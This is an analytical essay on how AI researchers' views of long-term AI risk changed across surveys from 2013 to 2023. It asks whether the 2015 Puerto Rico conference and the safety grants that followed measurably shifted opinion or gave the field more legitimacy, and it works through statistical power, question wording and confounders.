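A better test would be to choose a small random sample of authors and try hard to get answers from nearly all of them. Lilly proposed inviting about 4,000 people and paying each respondent $100, and Christiano agreed that something like this could be a good way to measure the bias. But payment might not be enough. Offering $50 raised the response rate substantially in a 2023 pilot, although Grace had tried $100 the year before and found that, if anything, fewer people answered.

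## Comparing answers from before and after 2015

The closest comparison shows almost no change in how dangerous AI researchers expected human-level machines to be. In 2013 the TOP100 respondents gave a bad outcome for humanity an average probability of 21%, and in 2016 the machine-learning researchers surveyed gave it 23%. But only 29 of the TOP100 answered, and the two surveys covered different people and defined human-level machine intelligence differently, so concern could have risen moderately without changing these figures much. The 2016 questions that most directly measured whether researchers took safety seriously had no counterpart before 2015.

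### What makes two survey figures differ

A change in opinion is only one of the things that can separate a figure from 2012–13 and a figure from 2016:

2016 figure − 2012–13 figure = change in opinion + difference between the populations + effect of wording + difference in non-response bias + sampling error

Sampling error is the error due to chance in which individuals end up among the respondents. It shrinks as the sample grows, but the other sources of error do not, so a 2016 survey of 10,000 people would have been just as vulnerable to a change of wording as a smaller one.

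The terms can also offset one another. Suppose researchers' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe really rose by six percentage points between 2013 and 2016. If machine-learning authors had always given estimates three points lower than the TOP100, and the new wording lowered answers by another two, the published figures would show a rise of only one point. Nobody knows whether something like this happened, because neither team measured any of these terms for the questions about risk.

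Grace and colleagues could have measured the effect of their stricter definition of HLMI by giving a random half of respondents the 2012–13 definition, just as they randomly varied the form of the question about dates. Instead, everyone received the stricter definition. For its 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* changed the definition of HLMI and many other questions, and AI Impacts later described much of the resulting data as not directly comparable with its own for that reason. By that standard, much of the 2016 data is not directly comparable with the 2012–13 data either.

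### Which questions have a counterpart

Müller and Bostrom kept their questionnaire short to encourage replies, so there is little to compare. The table lists the subjects of both questionnaires.

| Subject of the question | 2012–13 | 2016 | Counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research approaches likely to lead to HLMI | Yes | No | No |
| Years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a stricter definition in 2016 |
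| Chance of HLMI within a set number of years | No | Yes | No |
| Automation of particular jobs and of all labour | No | Yes | No |
| Dates for 32 narrower tasks | No | Yes | No |
| Progress so far in the respondent's own area | No | Yes | No |
| Chance of superintelligence within 2 and 30 years of HLMI | Yes | Yes | Yes, reworded |
| Chance that HLMI greatly speeds up technology | No | Yes | No |
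| Whether the intelligence explosion argument is correct | No | Yes | No |
| Outcome question | Yes | Yes | Yes, nearly the same wording |
| Effect of funding, hardware and other inputs on progress | No | Yes | No |
| Disagreements and misunderstandings about AI | No | Yes | No |
| Russell's argument | No | Yes | No |
| Safety-priority question | No | Yes | No |
| Familiarity with the subject | Self-rated expertise, from 0 to 9 | Amount of earlier thought about HLMI | No |

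The two surveys share only their questions about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, how quickly superintelligence would follow, and what the long-run outcome would be. Of these, only the outcome question is about whether HLMI would be good or bad.

The lack of earlier counterparts matters most for the question about safety research. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted society to give this research a higher priority. Opinion changed a great deal if 20% of the same population would have said so in 2013, but not at all if 47% would have. There is also no earlier figure to compare with the 70% who considered Russell's problem at least moderately important.

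The optional comments on the 2012–13 questionnaire are the nearest substitute. In those PT-AI published on its page, the roboticist Tijn van der Zant wrote that the investigators should have asked what research would make HLMI more likely to help people than to wipe them out. An anonymous respondent wanted major funding both for building general AI and for controlling its impact, and called the two equally worthwhile. Peter Eckersley thought people should try to maximise the odds that intelligent computers would be peaceful. So some respondents were asking for something like safety research, unprompted, before the Puerto Rico conference. But because commenting was optional and many respondents wrote about other things, the comments cannot be used to estimate what percentage held this view.

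### The outcome question

The most widely quoted results of the outcome question are means for 2012–13 and medians for 2016, which can differ widely for the same set of answers. If five people put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%, the median is 5% and the mean is 11.2%. If they gave the same answers in a later survey, a reader who saw the mean for the first survey and the median for the second would think that concern had halved.

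The means for 2016 make a proper comparison possible:

| Probability of each outcome (%) | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP100, mean | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| 2016, median | 20 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 2016, mean | 27 | 30 | 20 | 14 | 9 |
| Difference between the means | +7 | −10 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Comparing the means, the total for a good outcome went from 60% to 57%, and the total for a bad one from 21% to 23%. Comparing the top row with the medians instead makes researchers seem to have become both less worried and less hopeful, since "extremely bad" appears to fall from 8% to 5% and "on balance good" from 40% to 25%. Both declines are much smaller or disappear in the means.

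Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* contains a different mistake. It gives the average probability of catastrophe among technical researchers in the earlier survey as about 7%, then says that 5% of the experts in the 2016 survey predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. In fact, the median respondent gave that outcome a 5% probability.

Comparing medians would also be useful, because the claim about Puerto Rico concerns the mainstream of the field, and the mean can change when the median doesn't. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in later answers to the same question, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. The median for the TOP100 is unknown, and the PT-AI page that was meant to hold the individual answers no longer has them.

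The mean limits how high the TOP100's median could be. The 29 answers must add up to about 29 × 8 = 232 percentage points. If the median was *m*, at least 15 people answered *m* or more, so 15 × *m* cannot exceed 232, and *m* cannot be higher than about 15%. It could be as low as zero. The typical TOP100 respondent may therefore have been anywhere from much less worried than the typical 2016 respondent to three times as worried. If the ratio of median to mean was the same as in 2016, the TOP100's median was between 4% and 5%, but there is no way to check this.

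The means differ most for the good outcomes, with the probability of "on balance good" falling by ten points and that of "extremely good" rising by seven. The new wording could explain this, since it described a more capable machine, which would probably have more extreme effects, and the 2016 questionnaire also gave an example of an extremely good outcome. But a more powerful machine should also seem more dangerous, and the probability of an extremely bad outcome rose by only one point. Perhaps the machine-learning authors were less worried than the TOP100, or perhaps changing the example of the worst outcome from "existential catastrophe" to "human extinction" made that outcome sound narrower and so less likely.

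Nobody tested these explanations in 2016, but the 2023 survey shows that wording can have effects of the right size. The survey asked three direct questions about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, each to a different group of respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors* reports mean answers of 14%, 16% and 19%, compared with 9% for "extremely bad" in the outcome question. Respondents asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI gave a higher average probability than those asked about extinction caused by AI in any way, which is illogical because the broader event must be at least as likely. The paper also cites another study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

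Differences between populations can be just as large. In 2012–13, groups that answered the same question within a few months of each other gave average probabilities of catastrophe ranging from 6% to 24%. The TOP100 and the machine-learning authors were probably more alike than those groups, because both consisted mainly of technical researchers who had not been selected for an interest in the future of AI. Still, the TOP100 were senior researchers from across the field, while half of the 2016 respondents had worked in it for six years or less.

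The 2023 survey expanded from two publication venues to six. To check whether this affected the results, the investigators looked separately at people who had published at the original two venues and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. No one has published results for a group common to both the 2013 and 2016 surveys. Someone with the full 2016 data could at least compare the TOP100 with the most-cited 2016 respondents, who resemble the TOP100 more closely than the average respondent does.

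Even wording that stayed the same may have meant different things to different people. Richard Sutton, who later attended the Puerto Rico conference, complained in the comments published by PT-AI that the outcome question neglected the "compared to what" problem. A respondent could compare a world with HLMI to the present or to a future without it. Someone who expects climate change or war to make the future worse might call the same world "neutral" compared with the present and "on balance good" compared with a future without HLMI. The 2016 questionnaire kept this ambiguity, which could distort the comparison between surveys because they polled different populations, who may have read the question differently.

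### Dates and the speed of the transition

The published medians for the other two shared subjects can be compared directly. The dates below are given in years from the survey, which took place in 2013 for the TOP100. The 2016 dates come from the half of respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, as everyone was in 2012–13.

| Median answer | TOP100 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
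| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 11 | 15 |
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 37 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance of HLMI | 57 | 100 |
| Chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 50% |

The machine-learning authors gave later dates at every level of probability. Grace found this surprising because machine learning had progressed so much between the surveys, but less surprising given the stricter definition. If researchers in 2016 expected the harder achievement only three years further off than the TOP100 had expected the easier one, they may have become more optimistic about progress. The size of that change depends on how many years the stricter definition added, which nobody measured.

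Respondents' regions could also have affected the result. Müller and Bostrom noted that the United States was strongly represented in the TOP100, whereas only a quarter of the 2016 respondents had been undergraduates in North America. In 2016, respondents who had studied in North America expected HLMI 44 years later than those who had studied in Asia. If a group replaced North Americans making up a fifth of its members with people from Asia, its average date would be about nine years earlier (0.2 × 44), three times the gap between the two surveys. The TOP100 might therefore have given earlier dates if it had had the 2016 survey's regional mix, which would have widened the gap.

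The TOP100's dates for a 50% chance also had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) of 110 years. With 29 people, the margin of error is roughly 40 years in either direction, so a three-year difference is almost no evidence about whether expectations had changed.

The estimated chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI doubled, from 5% to 10%. Of all the differences between the surveys, this looks most like a rise in a risk-related belief, because a very fast transition would leave people little time to correct mistakes. But the 2016 question referred to "all professions" instead of "most professions", and it allowed the machines to be vastly cheaper instead of vastly more capable. The 2016 survey also defined HLMI as more advanced. Together, these changes may have lengthened or shortened the distance from HLMI to superintelligence.

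Chance could also account for the doubling. The median of 29 answers is the 15th in order of size, and the usual 95% confidence interval for it runs from the 9th answer to the 21st. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the 2016 answers lay between 1% and 25%. If the TOP100's answers were spread similarly, the interval would include both 5% and 10%. People also tend to choose round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% if only a few people answer differently.

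### How large a change could have been detected

The usual margin of error for a percentage is the range that would include the true figure in about 95 out of 100 random samples. For a share near one half among 29 people it is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 29) ≈ 0.18, or 18 percentage points in either direction.

For example, if the worried majority that Dafoe and Russell counted in the TOP100 was 15 people out of 29, or 52%, the margin of error is from 34% to 70%. If someone calculated the same share for 2016 and got 65%, it would still be unclear whether anything had changed.

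Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the earlier sample of 29, because 355 people answered the outcome question in 2016. The table below gives the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant, and the true change that would produce a significant result in four out of five pairs of surveys. The second figure is larger because chance can make a real change look smaller than it is.

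| What is compared | Difference needed for significance | True change detected four times out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents, near one half | 19 points | 27 points |
| Mean probability of "extremely bad", standard deviation 15 points | 6 points | 8 points |
| Mean probability of "extremely bad", standard deviation 22 points | 8 points | 12 points |

Nobody has published the standard deviation of the TOP100's answers to the outcome question. *Thousands of AI Authors* reports that 22 points is typical for the later questions about extinction. Answers to the outcome question were probably less spread out, since only one respondent in ten gave "extremely bad" a probability of 25% or more in 2023. A reasonable guess for their standard deviation is 15 points.

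For the surveys to be reasonably sure of detecting a change in a majority view, the share of researchers holding it would have had to rise from about 50% to 77%. The average probability of catastrophe would have had to rise from 8% to between 16% and 20%. If the conference had persuaded one researcher in ten to take the danger seriously, these surveys would probably have missed it. Even if all of the TOP100 had replied, and one treats them as a sample of eminent researchers, the smallest reliably detectable change in a share would have been about 16 points. Each survey would have needed about 390 respondents to detect a 10-point change.

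Even if Müller and Bostrom had asked about the priority of safety research in 2012–13, the comparison with 2016 might still have been inconclusive. If 30% of their TOP100 respondents had wanted it given more priority, the rise to 47% in 2016 would have been 17 points, just short of the 18 needed for statistical significance with about 180 answers in the later survey.

These calculations also understate the uncertainty in the comparison, because they assume that both groups were random samples of one population and answered the same question. The size of the understatement can't be calculated.

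### Do similar answers suggest that opinion was stable?

One could argue that the differences between the surveys make their similar results stronger evidence that opinion was stable. Even the Greek AI researchers surveyed in 2013 gave catastrophe an average probability of 6%, close to the TOP100's 8% and the 9% of 2016. If opinion had shifted a great deal, the other differences between the surveys would have had to cancel almost all of the shift, which would be quite a coincidence.

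This is a good argument against a very large change and a poor one against a moderate change. Suppose that differences in population, wording and non-response typically push the average probability of catastrophe up or down by about five points, which is modest compared with the effects seen within the surveys themselves. Sampling error adds about three points more. One can then calculate how likely a one-point rise in the published figures would be under different assumptions about what really happened:

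| Supposed true rise in the average probability of catastrophe | How many times more likely the published result would be if there had been no change |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.25 |
| 10 points | 3 |
| 15 points | 18 |

The published figures would be very surprising if researchers' average estimate had risen from 8% to 23%. But they are about what we would expect if it had risen from 8% to 13%, an increase of more than half. Someone who initially thought the smaller rise was as likely as no change should now think no change is only slightly more likely.

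The agreement on dates and on superintelligence adds little here, because neither question is about danger. Median probabilities also tend to be similar across surveys because so many people answer 5%, 10% or 50%. The median chance that technology would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors* describes the results for this group of questions as "remarkably stable". Over the same period, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome rose and fell by about five percentage points.

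The apparent stability also depends on which 2012–13 group is used as the baseline. Across all 170 responses from that survey, the average probability given to catastrophe was 18%, so a comparison with the 2016 figure of 9% would suggest that concern had halved. The AGI group's 24% would suggest an even steeper fall. The TOP100 are still the better baseline, but their figure is based on only 29 people's answers.

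## Whether the conference and grants caused a change

Even if AI researchers took long-term risk more seriously in 2016 than in 2013, the surveys cannot show that the Puerto Rico conference or its grants were the reason. A widely read book, warnings from famous people and rapid progress in AI all came in the same few years, and nobody recorded which respondents the conference had influenced. Later surveys found a clear change, but it came after 2016. The share of machine-learning researchers who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022.

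### Other possible causes

The claim that the conference changed opinion is a claim about what would have happened without it. If researchers would have become just as concerned anyway, the conference deserves no credit, however closely the change followed it. Several other events could have had the same effect:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2012 | A neural network from the University of Toronto wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning begins to spread through the field |
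| May 2014 | The physicist Stephen Hawking, with Russell, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, warns about advanced AI in a British newspaper |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| August and October 2014 | Musk calls AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, then compares building it to summoning a demon |
| December 2014 | Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race |
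| Early January 2015 | The Puerto Rico conference, the open letter and Musk's gift |
| Late January 2015 | Bill Gates says he is concerned about superintelligence |
| July 2015 | The Future of Life Institute announces the grants |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one |
| May–June 2016 | Grace and colleagues survey machine-learning authors |

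Hawking, Musk and Gates had a far larger audience than the conference did, but their warnings may have annoyed as many AI researchers as they persuaded. Russell had said in 2014 that some of his colleagues heard talk of risk as an attack on their field, and these warnings came from a physicist and two businessmen.

Progress in AI could have changed opinion without any advocacy. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked respondents whether their field had advanced faster in the first or second half of their career, and 67% chose the second half, while 10% chose the first. People who have watched their methods improve that quickly may start to wonder where the improvement will end. AlphaGo's victory came seven weeks before the survey opened, and the 42 people who received the survey's question about Go saw AlphaGo mentioned shortly before the questions on safety.

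Opinion in a field can also change because its members change. The median respondent in 2016 was six years into their career, so about half had started in 2010 or later, and many of them would not yet have been publishing in 2013. Suppose 36% of researchers wanted more safety research in 2013, and newcomers made up half of the field by 2016. If 60% of the newcomers wanted more and the older researchers had not changed their minds, the overall share would have risen by 12 percentage points, to 48%.

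These causes are hard to separate from the conference because several of them involved the same people. Musk recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014, attended the conference five months later and paid for most of the grants. Tegmark and Russell wrote the newspaper article with Hawking and then helped to organise the meeting. The conference may therefore have resulted from growing interest rather than caused it. The book may also have influenced AI researchers through the conference, since many of them would have been more willing to listen to Russell than to a philosopher. In that case, both the book and the conference would have contributed, and no survey could separate their effects.

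### How few people attended or won grants

About 80 people attended the Puerto Rico conference, and 37 teams won grants. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors. If all the guests and lead researchers had been among those authors, the guests would have made up 5% of the group and the 37 lead researchers 2%. The true shares must have been much smaller, since the guests included entrepreneurs, economists and philosophers, and several grants went to policy projects.

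The 2016 survey was too small to show whether the conference changed its guests' minds. If all 80 guests had belonged to the surveyed population and had decided at the conference that safety research deserved more priority, the share of that population holding this view would have risen by five percentage points. Only 167 people answered the question, so the margin of error was nearly eight points in either direction.

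The nearly 300 grant proposals involved more people. If each had come from a different NIPS or ICML author, the applicants would have made up 18% of the authors contacted. But deep learning was under-represented among the winners, which suggests that many applicants worked in other parts of AI. People who apply for safety grants are also probably already more favourable to the subject than their colleagues.

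To raise support for safety research by 20 points, the conference would have had to change the minds of about 330 of the 1,634 authors within 16 months, or about four for every guest. This is quite possible, because guests talk to their colleagues and thousands of people signed the open letter. But most of the effect would then have come through conversations, news reports and the letter, and researchers were hearing about Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings in the same ways.

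### How someone could have measured the effect

A panel survey that questioned the same 400 researchers in late 2014 and again in 2016 would have removed the problem of newcomers and shown who had changed their minds. It could not have shown why, because nearly all of the researchers would have heard about AlphaGo and many about *Superintelligence*.

Comparing participants with similar non-participants would have controlled for those shared influences. Suppose the share of attendees who wanted more safety research rose from 60% before the conference to 80% afterwards, while support among comparable researchers who did not attend rose from 40% to 50%. Attendees' support rose by 20 points, but 10 of those points would probably have been gained without the conference, so the conference would account for the other 10. Someone who surveyed both groups only afterwards would have found a 30-point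 gap and might have credited the conference with all of it, although 20 points of the gap existed beforehand.

This mistake is easy to make because people who already care about a subject are more likely to learn about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or it may be that only worried people bother to learn about them. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right.

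The grants offered a better comparison. Applicants who narrowly won a grant were probably much like those who narrowly missed one, so if their views later differed, the money would be a likely reason. But too few applicants were near the cutoff to detect anything except a very large effect. The comparison would also have measured only the effect of winning a grant, while the call for proposals may have influenced everyone who considered applying.

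The simplest design is to ask the same people just before and just after the event. Nothing like AlphaGo is likely to happen in the four days between, so any change probably comes from the event itself. Nobody is known to have done this in Puerto Rico. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a survey of this kind at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who had named January 2015 as the turning point, spoke for about 13 minutes, presenting the case that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

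About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. They chose one of seven probability bands for AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the change, since the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Another 29 moved up and six moved down.

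| How much people had previously heard about the arguments | Number | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

If the guests in Puerto Rico had reacted the same way, the meeting would have influenced people who had barely considered long-term risk and made little difference to Bostrom or Yudkowsky. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. The survey also had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares point out that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree. A second survey a year later would have shown whether the change lasted, which matters more for a claim about a turning point than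 people's opinions right after a talk.

In 2016, Grace and colleagues could also have asked whether respondents had read the open letter, had applied for a grant, or knew anyone who had been to the conference. The answers would not have proved that any of these had an effect, but if hardly anyone had heard of the conference, it would have been hard to credit the conference with much influence.

### The grant to AI Impacts

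The project behind the 2016 survey was one of the 37 grant winners. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced that the Future of Life Institute had awarded the project $49,310, less than 1% of the programme's money, for a year's work from September 2015. Together with $8,700 from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the grant was enough to fund one part-time researcher until September 2016, by which time the survey had closed.

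The project's summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes plans to compare the computing power of the brain with that of supercomputers and to look for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. It does not mention a survey of researchers, so the Institute doesn't seem to have chosen the project in order to get one, although the survey paper acknowledges the Institute's support.

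The grant creates a conflict of interest, because the programme would look more successful if respondents were concerned about AI. The investigators also chose the questions, and their broad definition of safety research made it easy for respondents to say that society should do more of it. These are good reasons for people with no connection to the programme to repeat the survey. The 2019 survey does not fully meet that need, because Dafoe and Baobao Zhang worked on both surveys and Open Philanthropy helped fund both.

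The funding does not imply that the investigators slanted the results. They published their questions and reported that 63% of respondents thought work on Russell's problem less valuable than other work in AI, a finding that funders of such work would not have wanted. A small general grant is also unlikely to have changed the views of an organisation that already cared about the subject.

The grant also helped fund the organisation that measured opinion in 2016. No similar project had surveyed NIPS and ICML authors in 2014, so some of the concern that seemed new in 2016 may have existed for years before anyone asked about it.

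### Open Philanthropy's review of the grants

The fullest assessment of the grants' effects is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Its staff thought the programme had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they could do on safety, and had increased "the perceived legitimacy and necessity" of such research, but they were uncertain how large these benefits were. They did not survey anyone, and their only figures on researchers' exposure to the subject were the Institute's own counts of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended.

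The staff also tried to judge which projects would have happened without the programme:

| Projects | Staff's judgment |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 others | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the programme |
| 6 on policy and strategy | At least some would probably have happened anyway |
| 8 by people or groups in the effective altruism community | Somewhat likely to have pursued similar work anyway |

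By this estimate, a large minority of the grants may have changed little about what people worked on. The staff had also become more worried about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while the researchers continued work they would have done anyway. If this was common, the number of safety projects could have grown much faster than interest in safety. The staff were also surprised by how cheap many projects were. A number had budgets averaging around $60,000 a year, which the staff thought would not cover one graduate student.

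Some of the likelier effects were indirect. A programme director at the National Science Foundation, a large US government research funder, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy thought an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, might be related to the interest in the grants, but had no specific evidence for this.

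The review was not independent. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the programme, one of the reviewers had helped run it, and the Institute's staff read the text before publication. The reviewers still thought Open Philanthropy's grant had added relatively little to the programme's wider effects, since the programme would have gone ahead anyway. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the line for funding before Open Philanthropy offered its money, and two of those eight seemed to have made less progress than expected.

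According to the review, the projects had been running for a year and a half in April 2017, so they were only seven or eight months old when the 2016 survey opened. One event that the staff singled out as useful, a workshop at the 2016 ICML conference, took place in late June, when the survey was almost over. Most of the papers and workshops that might have persuaded machine-learning researchers therefore came too late to affect the answers. The answers could reflect the effect of the conference, the letter and the announcement of the grants, but hardly that of the research the grants funded.

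### When opinion changed on later surveys

Later surveys included several of the 2016 questions, so their results show roughly when some opinions changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares the answers from 2016, 2022 and 2023, and *Forecasting AI Progress* gives the 2019 answers to the outcome question.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritise safety research more | 49% | Different definition | 68% | 70% |
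| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The 49% for 2016 is a recalculation of the 47% in the original paper. The rise to 68% is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for the difference is about nine points. A change in who replied is also unlikely to explain it. If support had stayed at 49%, people who wanted more safety research would have had to be 2.2 times as likely as others to answer in 2022, assuming no such bias in 2016. The rise is more notable because safety research grew after 2016, which should have made people who wanted a fixed amount of it more likely to answer "about the same".

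Answers about Russell's argument changed in the same direction. The share who called the problem it describes very important or among the most important in the field rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023, and the share who thought it harder than other problems rose from 33% to 57%. Respondents in 2023 also rated work on the problem as more valuable than those in 2016 had, though most still did not consider it more valuable than other work in AI.

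Expectations of catastrophe did not follow this pattern. The median probability fell from 5% to 2% in 2019 and was back at 5% in 2022. Wording may partly explain the fall, because most of the 2019 respondents read about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than a typical paid worker, a less extreme prospect than machines that do everything better and more cheaply. On a scale from −2 ("extremely bad") to +2 ("extremely good"), the average answer was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, which is not a statistically significant difference. The same calculation for the TOP100 in 2013 gives 0.51.

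The 2019 survey included the only panel in this series. The investigators wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to earlier forecasts. The year by which this group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The investigators combined the panel's answers to the outcome question with everyone else's and did not report how individuals' answers had changed. The panel also began in 2016, so it could not have shown what happened in January 2015.

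The 2022 and 2023 surveys provide a before-and-after test of events similar to those of 2015, but on a larger scale. The 2022 survey closed in early August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the next one opened in October 2023, many prominent researchers had signed two public letters about the dangers of AI, one of them organised by the Future of Life Institute, and several governments had begun to discuss regulation. Yet support for more safety research rose only from 68% to 70%, a difference well within the margin of error. Over the same period, the date by which respondents thought HLMI had an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, so the surveys could detect a sudden change of mind.

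It is reasonable to expect that the smaller events of 2015 had no larger effect on this question. The comparison is inexact, though, because by 2022 two thirds of respondents already wanted more safety research, which left fewer people to persuade, and the subject was no longer new to most of them. A letter may have more effect when it is the first that researchers have seen.

Newer results are scarce. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts described the results as "coming soon", but they do not seem to have appeared. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the nearest question from the 2023 survey, respondents were asked which rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's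 future, and 35% chose a slower one. Concern may well have increased since then, but the two questions are too different to measure by how much.

### What a rise after 2016 says about 2015

The later results weaken the claim that January 2015 was the turning point for private opinion. Sixteen months after the conference, about half of machine-learning researchers did not want society to give safety research more priority. Support rose by 19 points over the next six years. If the conference began a change in opinion, most of the researchers who changed their minds may have done so much later.

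The comparison between 2013 and 2016 could have missed a real change. Between 2016 and 2022, support for safety research rose a great deal, while the median probability of catastrophe was the same in both years. Support could also have risen between 2013 and 2016, when the average probability of catastrophe hardly changed, but nobody had asked the earlier respondents about safety research.

Without a figure for 2013, the published results fit three very different histories equally well. Support could have risen steadily by about three points a year from 40% in 2013, in which case the conference made no visible difference. It could have been 30% until the end of 2014 and jumped to 49% after the conference. Or it could have stayed at 49% throughout and started to rise only after 2016.

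Some of the later rise could also have been a delayed effect of the conference and grants. The grants lasted for up to three years, and research takes time to reach people who were not involved in it. According to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median respondent in 2023 had spent only five years in their main area of AI. A student who started in 2018 might never have heard of the Puerto Rico conference but still have learned about safety from a supervisor with one of the grants, or from a paper funded by one.

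The same student would also have seen language models improve and read about biased algorithms and faked videos, all reasons to want more safety research. A longer supposed delay leaves time for more of these other reasons to arise, and a claim that allows for any delay would fit almost any rise in concern. Testing the claim requires a prediction of where the effect should appear first. For example, if the grants changed opinion through teaching and daily contact, researchers in departments that won a grant should have come to support safety research earlier than those in similar departments whose proposals narrowly failed.

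## What opinion surveys cannot show about legitimacy

None of the surveys of 2012–16 asked AI researchers whether their colleagues would respect someone who worked on long-term risk, hire that person or publish the work. The answers show what respondents privately thought, but a subject's standing in a field also depends on what people there believe their colleagues think. If the Puerto Rico conference mainly changed those beliefs, even perfect surveys with the same questions before and after it would have missed the change. Other evidence of the subject's standing in these years is patchy, and much of it comes from people who wanted the subject to succeed.

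### Private approval and apparent approval

In 1995 the sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a "generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are desirable or proper by some group's standards. Johnson, Dowd and Ridgeway compared this with other definitions in *Legitimacy as a Social Process* (2006) and concluded that legitimacy depends on "apparent, though not necessarily actual, consensus". The idea goes back to Max Weber, who observed that people follow rules they presume most others accept, even when they privately disagree.

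Sociologists call a person's own approval "propriety" and the appearance of general approval "validity". *The "Macro" and the "Micro" of Legitimacy* (Bitektine and Haack, 2015) describes how apparent agreement silences people who disagree. In its example, hockey fans avoid criticising the local team in front of one another, even when it keeps losing and has repeated scandals.

Researchers can avoid a subject because they underestimate how many of their colleagues approve of it. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers privately think a subject is worth studying, but each of the 60 believes that only about 20 colleagues agree. None of them mentions it at a seminar or lets a student write a thesis on it, and everyone takes the silence as further evidence that the subject is disreputable. An anonymous survey would show 60% approval even though nobody works on the subject.

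Suppose that only 30 of 100 AI researchers approve of research on long-term risk, but everyone believes that 70 do. The doubters keep quiet because they think they are in the minority. Departments advertise posts in the subject and reviewers treat papers about it as normal work, even though an anonymous survey finds 30% approval.

A field can also move from low to high standing without anyone changing their opinion of it. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers support the field. If ten eminent supporters sign a public letter, the others may raise their estimate of how many colleagues approve from 20 to 55. The supporters then start to talk about the work, supervise students and submit papers, but an anonymous survey would show 60% support both before and after the letter.

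Haack and Sieweke (2020) note in *Advancing the Measurement of Organizational Legitimacy, Reputation, and Status* that people are especially likely to misjudge one another's opinions when they have weak ties and communicate little. This probably describes AI in 2014, when the field had thousands of members and few of them discussed long-term risk. They also cite evidence that beliefs about what other people think can predict behaviour better than private opinions do. Jachimowicz and colleagues found in 2018 that people who thought their community supported saving energy made more effort to save it, whereas their own opinion of it did not predict their behaviour. Haack and Sieweke therefore recommend separate questions, one beginning "in my personal view" and the other "most people would consider".

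### What the surveys asked instead

Müller and Bostrom asked about research approaches, dates, superintelligence and outcomes, and Etzioni asked only about a date. Grace and colleagues came closer to asking about standing with their questions on the value of work on Russell's problem and the priority of safety research, but they still asked for respondents' own opinions. The right-hand column shows how they could have asked about standing.

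| What respondents answered | A similar question about standing |
|---|---|
| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | What share of NIPS and ICML authors would say that it does? |
| How valuable is it to work on this problem today? | Would you advise a doctoral student to work on it? |
| How much should society prioritise AI safety research? | Would your department interview a candidate who mainly did such research? |
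| How likely is an extremely bad outcome? | Would reviewers think less of a paper that mentioned this possibility? |

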